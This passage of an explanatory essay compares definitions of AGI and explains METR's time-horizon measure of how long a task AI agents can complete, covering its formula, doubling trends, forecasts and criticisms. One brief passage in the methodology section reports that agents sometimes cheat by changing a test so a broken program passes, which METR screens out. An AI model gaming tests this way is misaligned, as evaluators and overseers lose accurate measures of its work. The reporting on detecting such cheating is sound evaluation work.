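The September wording replaces the amount of hardware in Altman's post with a task length. This is more informative, because a few days of a researcher's time is a measure of what the system can do. But OpenAI published the new wording at the same time as it claimed to have met it, so nobody outside the company could have used it to judge progress during the year. The word "including" also leaves unclear what share of the tasks take days and how many of those the system completes. Limiting the tasks to "well-defined" ones excludes much of what makes research hard, since turning a vague question into a clear task can take longer than the task itself.

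The description of the second goal has changed too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it in 2025 as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described an "automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The two descriptions are compatible if supervision means something like the oversight a university gives its professors. If it means daily direction, the researcher would be closer to a better intern. OpenAI doesn't specify a task length, speed or success rate for this goal.

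Altman prefers such targets to a definition of AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he called the term "hugely overloaded" and said OpenAI would define what a true automated researcher means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

### Economic value and human abilities

OpenAI's charter has an older definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not mention task length or speed, but both could still matter in practice because employers pay for finished work and often pay more to get it sooner. The definition also does not specify how to measure "most". Counting hours worked would give a lot of weight to common jobs such as driving and caring for people, while counting wages would give more weight to law and software. An AI confined to a computer might therefore meet the definition if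 work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It leaves out economic value, describing its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people and scores ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. An AI must score 100% in total to count as AGI.

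This definition measures speed on simple tasks. The tests cover reading, writing, arithmetic, reaction time, finding a target in a picture and moving a pointer. A model that writes far faster than any person can therefore still lose marks, perhaps for moving a pointer too slowly. It also earns no extra marks for exceeding a fixed standard, whereas Amodei's definition requires ten times human speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 3 of the 10 points for speed, although their total scores were 27% and 57% respectively.

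The score doesn't include task length, but one of the ten abilities, storing long-term memories, is closely related to it. Both models scored zero on this ability, and an employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would struggle with a month-long project. An agent can partly compensate by keeping notes in files, but the two approaches disagree on whether that should count. A test based on task length gives full credit for any method that completes the task. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately to find out whether a system has an ability or is compensating for lacking it. Task-length tests are more useful for predicting which jobs AI will take over, while separate ability tests are better at showing why an agent fails when the job changes.

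### Claims that long-running agents are already AGI

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia declared in *2026: This is AGI* that AGI had arrived. It defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and said that "long-horizon agents are functionally AGI". In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent takes 31 minutes to search job profiles, switch to videos of conference talks, check which speakers have an online following, and draft an email to the one promising candidate who may be ready to change jobs.

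That figure is running time, and the essay does not give the time a recruiter would need. Sequoia again seems to mean running time when it says that agents "can probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". But its forecast that they will do a day's work by 2028 refers to the time a human expert would take, so the two cannot be plotted on the same curve without a figure for task speed. Sequoia says openly that it is an investor and that its definition is "functional", and it admits that agents still make things up and lose track of what they are doing. Because the definition is so loose, it is easy to say that AGI has arrived, and it is hard to tell what would have counted as evidence that it hadn't.

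Other claims that AGI has arrived use different criteria. *AGI is here*, a post from February 2026, uses criteria that its author might have given in 2018: novel reasoning, planning, and achieving goals. The research firm Forrester published its own definition and later announced, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that OpenAI's model Astra met it. Todd disagrees in *Do we already have AGI?*, calling current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI". According to Todd, Ben Goertzel introduced the term in about 2007 to contrast with "narrow" AI that could, for example, only play chess. The 2026 systems have a good claim to be AGI in that original sense.

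The commentator Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied in January 2026 that people do many useful kinds of mental work that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Cotra thought agents did worse on long, open-ended projects, even as they beat experts on one-off tasks, because they still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory.

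The example concerns one model, and later models may well overcome it. Cotra's more lasting complaint is that people can read phrases like "virtually all" in "massively different ways", so arguments about AGI settle little. Cotra suggests a different milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs and machines that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine materials, make chips, build power stations and repair all their equipment. No amount of success on week-long assignments would be enough, because the work would never end and no humans would be left to assign it. The milestone also depends on whether people have put AI and robots in charge of those industries, so AI could have the necessary abilities for some time before reaching it. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not reach the milestone within ten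 years.

### The definitions compared

A dash in the table means that the definition does not specify the point.

| Definition | Task length | Success rate | Field | Human comparator | Speed | Copies | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Hours, days or weeks | – | Most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winner | 10–100× in reading and acting | Millions | Clarification |
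| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Any that a human can manage | – | All human thinking | A human intellect | "Much faster" | – | – |
| t-AGI (Ngo) | *t* | – | Most cognitive tasks | Most experts, given time *t* | None required | Any number | – |
| (t,n)-AGI (Ngo) | *t* | – | Cognitive tasks | Any group of *n* people | None required | Any number | – |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | 10 years of a large group's work | "Reliably" | Virtually all | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | About 10× or more | One or many | – |
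| Superhuman coder (Lifland and Jurkovic) | – | – | Coding for AI research | The company's best engineer | 30× task speed | 30 per research engineer, on 5% of computing budget | People choose the research |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Up to a few days for some tasks | – | Well-defined research tasks | Skilled researcher | – | – | Direction |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | – | – | Deep learning and alignment | – | – | – | Supervision |
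| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | – | – | Most economically valuable work | Humans | – | – | Little ("highly autonomous") |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | – | 100% of the total score | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Human level on simple tasks | – | – |
| Self-sufficient population (Cotra) | No end | – | All that AIs need to survive and multiply | – | – | Enough to keep multiplying | None |

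None of these definitions sets a required success rate for tasks of a given length, so a company and its critics could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system meets the definition.

Suppose a system can complete coding tasks that take a typical engineer a week but cannot run a meeting. It talks over people, misses that two of them disagree, and ends the meeting without a decision. Forrester describes a similar weakness in current AI. It calls collaboration "the thin leg" and says current AI does not negotiate trade-offs or build up shared understanding the way a colleague does.

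The system could count as a research intern if its coding is research work, because a person directs it and can hold the meetings. It could also count as a superhuman coder if it is fast and cheap enough. If the best engineer needs 20 hours for one of the week-long jobs, the system would have to finish it in about 40 minutes to be 30 times as fast.

Suppose a system can do a week of coding at a time but cannot handle a meeting. Whether it is a t-AGI depends on what else it can do. If meetings are its only weakness, it might be a 1-week AGI, because a t-AGI only has to beat experts on most tasks. But a system that cannot handle a meeting will probably also struggle with therapy, negotiation and supervising projects. If coding is its only strength, it isn't even a 1-hour AGI. Whether it meets the charter definition also depends on how much valuable work requires dealing with people.

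It fails Bostrom's definition, which covers everything a human intellect can do. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it would lose points for conversation and for understanding other minds. It also fails Amodei's definition, even though that requires skill only in "most" fields. Amodei requires the system to use a remote worker's tools better than the most capable humans, and remote workers run video meetings. A manager could hold the meeting instead and send the agent a list of decisions, but that is more help than answering its requests for clarification.

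## The time horizon: how task length becomes a measurement

METR's time horizon pairs a task length with a success rate, whereas Amodei, Ngo and OpenAI name task lengths without saying how often a system must succeed.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks. Of the original 170, METR wrote 66 shorter ones for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and took the rest from RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections that test research and software engineering skills. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* dropped 15 tasks and added 73, which brought the total to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Most of the tasks METR dropped or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

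The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Nearly all are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives the example of making a Python program run faster on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about 8 hours. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result.

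METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person affects less than the ordinary average. If three people take 1, 2 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, or about 3.2 hours, while the ordinary average is about 6.3.

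When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. This is most common for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. Cost is one obstacle to timing more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

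METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, to choose a harness and fix failures that do not reflect the model's ability. It then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on running time and on the amount of text the model can process. An agent that succeeds in four of its six runs has a success rate of 67% on that task. The evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and some tasks need repairs.

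The software used to run the tasks affects the measured time horizon. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of this variation was chance, and only o3 and the older GPT-4o had scores that differed significantly between the two systems.

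METR also has to screen out cheating, because an agent can sometimes earn a passing score without doing the job, for instance by changing a test so that a broken program passes. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough text allowance, since an agent that runs out may fail a task it could have done.

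Finally, METR plots success against task length and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its own tasks and runs, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits a new curve to each sample. The spread of the resulting estimates gives a confidence interval, which often runs from about half the original estimate to about double it. The interval is this wide because a few hundred tasks cover a huge range of lengths, and a different selection of tasks could give a different estimate.

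### The formula and a worked example

The curve has this formula:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings that separate the task from the horizon. When the task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the formula gives 1/2.

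Two points on the curve are enough to work out the rest. As a historical example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's August 2025 time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

1. The 50% horizon is 137 minutes, which is 5.48 times the 80% horizon, or 2.45 doublings.
2. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57.
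3. An 8-hour task is 3.5 times as long as the 50% horizon, or 1.81 doublings. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(0.57 × 1.81)), a success rate of about 26%.
4. A 40-hour task is 4.13 doublings beyond the horizon, and the success rate is about 9%.

The curve is fairly flat. GPT-5 would fail one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes but complete about one in four that take a whole working day, so a horizon of about two hours doesn't separate tasks the model can do from tasks it can't.

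Requiring a higher success rate makes the time horizon much shorter. On the same curve, GPT-5's 90% horizon is 9 minutes and its 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects these horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

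Predictions far from the 50% point also depend on the type of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures there tend to flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For models recent in March 2026, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to GPT-5, its 50% horizon would be 89 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 50 minutes, and its predicted success rate on 8-hour tasks would drop from 26% to about 2%.

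### What counts as one task

METR counts a task as long only if it is a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not qualify. A search for a few facts in a text of 10 million words does not qualify either, because many readers could split the text between them.

The rule is harder to apply as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that larger amounts of human work are easier to divide. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the last. A simple browser game that takes 8 hours to build has parts, such as the rules and the graphics, but they affect each other so much that one person would probably finish it fastest. In a month-long project to build an online shop, several people can work on separate parts at the same time, and may even benefit from writing down how the parts fit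 together.

Projects that take one person a year or more nearly always split into shorter tasks. Cotra suggests that many are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. A possible exception is a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

If Cotra is right, horizons may stop mattering beyond a certain length. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle software projects of any size if some agents divided up the work and others did the pieces. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people benefit from an overall understanding of a project that their written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the method could still work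 for many projects.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would. A job that takes one person a year but a team only three weeks would then count as a three-week task. This would give less credit for work that divides easily, but timing a team would cost even more than timing one person.

### The horizons since March 2025

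When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model it had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table gives METR's estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra, who now works at METR.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
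|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) |

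The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The starting date makes an even larger difference. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 89 days if the trend starts in 2024. If it starts in 2019, with the old estimates used for the earliest models, the doubling time is 196 days. Horizons grow about 17-fold a year at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower one. Anyone quoting a doubling time therefore needs to say which years it covers.

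METR fits an exponential trend, in which each doubling takes the same time, because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. A trend that eventually levels off would look the same in its early stages, so the data cannot rule one out. METR had seen no sign of levelling off, and says small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it might happen.

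The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

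Doublings of task length may not all represent equal progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the agent usually fails. Without them, a curve that crosses 50% at 60 hours may fit the data almost as well as one that crosses at 12. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in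 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure doesn't cover work that needs judgement, on which models still did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

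The November figure does not fit the trend in the table. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months METR reported. At METR's rate, 27 hours in November would mean about 5 hours in February, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Either the February estimate was too high, which its wide interval allows, or the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones of the same length.

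### How 27 hours compares with "days or weeks"

A horizon counts human working time, so 27 hours is about three and a half 8-hour days. At a 50% success rate, the best public models could therefore do software tasks that take people days, as Amodei's definition requires, but not yet tasks that take weeks. Faisal cites a report by The Information that models can finish tasks that take "about a work week", but 27 hours is only about two-thirds of a 40-hour week.

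Requiring a higher success rate would shorten the horizon considerably. If the curve for the 27-hour model had the same slope as GPT-5's in August 2025, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. It would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks and 29% of 80-hour ones. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the newer model's slope could be quite different.

The time horizon also depends on how precise the instructions are. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and had adapted a large game for another system. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications. METR's tasks have clear goals but leave more for the agent to work out.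 A developer could therefore claim to have met the "weeks" condition by choosing jobs in which people had already decided exactly what to build.

The next table shows when the 50% horizon would reach a working week, month and year if it kept doubling at a constant rate from 27 hours on 20 November 2026. The dates are arithmetic, not a forecast. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months and that the slope matches GPT-5's.

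| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | 50% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 50% horizon, doubling every 7 months | 80% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 | May 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 | June 2029 |

The later dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the 27-hour figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of the error ErnestScribbler considered for the human times, the dates in the 3.6-month columns would move by just over four months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 would delay a year-long horizon by 21 months.

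Confirming the later dates would also be difficult. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of work for one person. Doing the same with year-long tasks would take 100 years. METR would also have to find year-long tasks that do not divide into shorter ones, and Cotra doubts that many exist.

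### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress that year fairly convincing. On that view, the 50% horizon might already have reached 8 hours, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up without a very large jump. In the table, the first estimate longer than 8 hours is for Claude Opus 4.6, six months later.

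A more extreme forecast, from one of the curves in *AI 2027*, missed by more. Each doubling on that curve takes less time than the one before, and a commenter on tdo's post noted that it put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. That was nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any model would get there that year. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5's, about 5 hours at a 50% success rate. If its success rate fell with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would have been about an hour.

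*METR Time Horizons*, a post that followed the January 2026 update, put growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

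Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the most instructive, because Cotra abandoned it after seven weeks. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20, but Cotra thought progress might have sped up. Cotra put a 60% chance on a result between about 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was then estimated to have a 12-hour horizon. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

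The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the March one. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, still within Cotra's original range. However, the March guess was about tasks like those in METR's older set, and the November figure comes from harder tasks. Applied to the February figure of 12 hours, the same doubling time would give about 97 hours by the end of December, almost exactly Cotra's March guess. The forecast that looks better therefore depends on which set of tasks METR uses, and the older set can no longer measure horizons that long.

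## Whether one number can describe the length of work an AI can do

A time horizon summarizes about a thousand attempts at tasks as a single length of time. Critics have questioned nearly every step in this calculation, and METR's own staff raised several of the objections. Some objections concern the level (whether a model's horizon is 27 hours or 12), some the trend (how quickly horizons double), and others the use of a task length to define advanced AI.

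| Objection | Does it change the level? | Does it change the trend? | Does it matter for a definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% success rate is too low | Yes, enormously at high success rates | Probably not much | Yes |
| Doublings are not equal steps | Only slightly for the best models | It changes what the trend means | Yes, for tasks longer than anyone has tested |
| The human times are uncertain | Yes, by a factor of up to about 2.3 | By less than 10% in tests so far | Mainly for a system close to the required length |
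| The humans are new to the work | Yes | Not if newcomers are always slower by the same factor | Yes |
| Other fields differ from software | Yes, by a factor of 40 to 100 in one case | Not much in the fields METR has compared | Yes |
| The tasks are easy to check | Yes, by an unknown amount | Possibly | Yes |

### How often the agent must succeed

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into horizons at other success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure for each minute of human working time could explain agents' results on METR's original tasks. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

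S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task. If it gets that far into a longer task, it also has a 50% chance of getting through the next 27 hours' worth of work. One reason to expect this pattern, given in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task may consist of many steps, and failing at any of them could end the attempt.

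Rearranging the formula gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/S). For a success rate of 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, so a 27-hour half-life gives an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours. For 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145, so the horizon is 23 minutes.

Ord later accepted that the hazard was probably not constant, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). This matches Ord's original model when the shape *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and had changed little as models improved.

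The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon. The third is METR's logistic curve with the slope it had for GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks | Success on 80-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 min | 8.7 hours | 36% | 13% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.4 min | 4.1 hours | 42% | 26% |
| METR's logistic curve | 6 min | 5 hours | 42% | 29% |

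The Weibull and logistic curves give nearly the same success rates for tasks of a few hours or more, but they differ for the very short tasks that an agent almost always completes. In Hamilton's fits the gap was wider than in the table, and the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The logistic curve fitted the data slightly better, but he slightly preferred the Weibull because he thought it more plausible before taking the data into account.

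More data of the current kind would not settle this question. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

People's success rates also fall with task length, but more gradually, with a *k* of about 0.37. Suppose a person with a *k* of 0.37 and an agent with a *k* of 0.6 both have a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The person would complete 81% of one-hour tasks and the agent 91%. On tasks of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, the person would succeed 15% of the time and the agent 3%. The two would be equal under a definition that gave only the 50% horizon.

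Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling hazard in time-horizon curves does not support the conclusion that agents become steadier after a good start, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent will complete 73% of 1-hour tasks, 45% of 4-hour tasks and 42% of 5-hour tasks. It will therefore seem to have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour but only a 7% chance of failing in the fifth, if it gets that far. The hazard is constant within each task, and it only appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

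Zhao proves that if a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes and its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, so its curve doesn't show which of the three is true.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the variation must therefore lie between tasks. Zhao cites another analysis of repeated runs, which accounts for those differences and implies a *k* of about 1.6. That would mean the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

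This result also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps every time, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

The answer would affect how people use agents. If errors build up during a task, a person could help by checking the work at intervals. If there are some tasks the agent can't do, people would do better to identify them beforehand and give them to someone else.

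An agent's headline figure, its 50% horizon, can fall when the agent becomes more reliable on short tasks. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

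The choice of curve matters much less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with a constant-hazard curve on a set of mathematics problems. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and similar horizons.

### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Every doubling of task length takes up the same space on METR's chart, but some doublings are much harder for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian showed this with results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

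Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI from which models had completed it, then related that difficulty to the time the task takes a person. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which gives a straight line when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes was only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes.

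To test whether the spline's extra flexibility improved predictions, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on them. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain was for models from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curve.

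The finding therefore barely changes the level of recent horizons, and it doesn't remove the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. But part of the rise during the GPT-4 period reflects a range of task lengths in which longer tasks were barely harder, so that part represents less progress than it appears to on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from the spline did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how models have improved, even where the hours and minutes on its axis are misleading.

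A definition needs the length in hours and minutes, however. None of METR's 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off again, a model could go from day-long to week-long tasks with little improvement. If it rises more steeply, that step could take much longer than the trend implies.

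Forecasts have a similar problem. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to the January 2026 data. All four fit equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. Moss also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can refer either to a typical task of that length or to one chosen at random. According to Zhao, the choice between the two changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten.

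### How long the tasks take people

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although about 29% of these times are experts' estimates. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four.

When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the horizon estimates, their confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would hardly affect the doubling time.

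Some possible corrections also have opposite effects. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. But METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Applying the two corrections in turn to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon gives about 11 to 12 hours.

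The trend is more vulnerable to errors that affect only long tasks, for which METR relies mostly on estimates. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The November 2026 horizons could be wrong for the same reason.

### New hires and experienced employees

METR times people who are new to the project, so it thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in their usual job. If an experienced employee could do a 27-hour task in a third of the time, the same result would mean that an agent can do about nine hours of that employee's work.

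The comparison is still fair to the agent, which also starts with no background knowledge. An employer could give it the project's documents and past discussions, but METR's self-contained tasks do not test how well it would use them. Amodei's definition compares powerful AI to a smart employee without specifying how long the employee has been in the job.

The trend would stay the same if familiarity saved the same share of the time on every task. But it might save a larger share on long projects, where a newcomer has more to learn. In that case, horizons measured against experienced staff would grow more slowly than METR's.

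Another objection is that METR holds AI to a fixed success rate, even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead estimates the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. The post suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI would match human reliability at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

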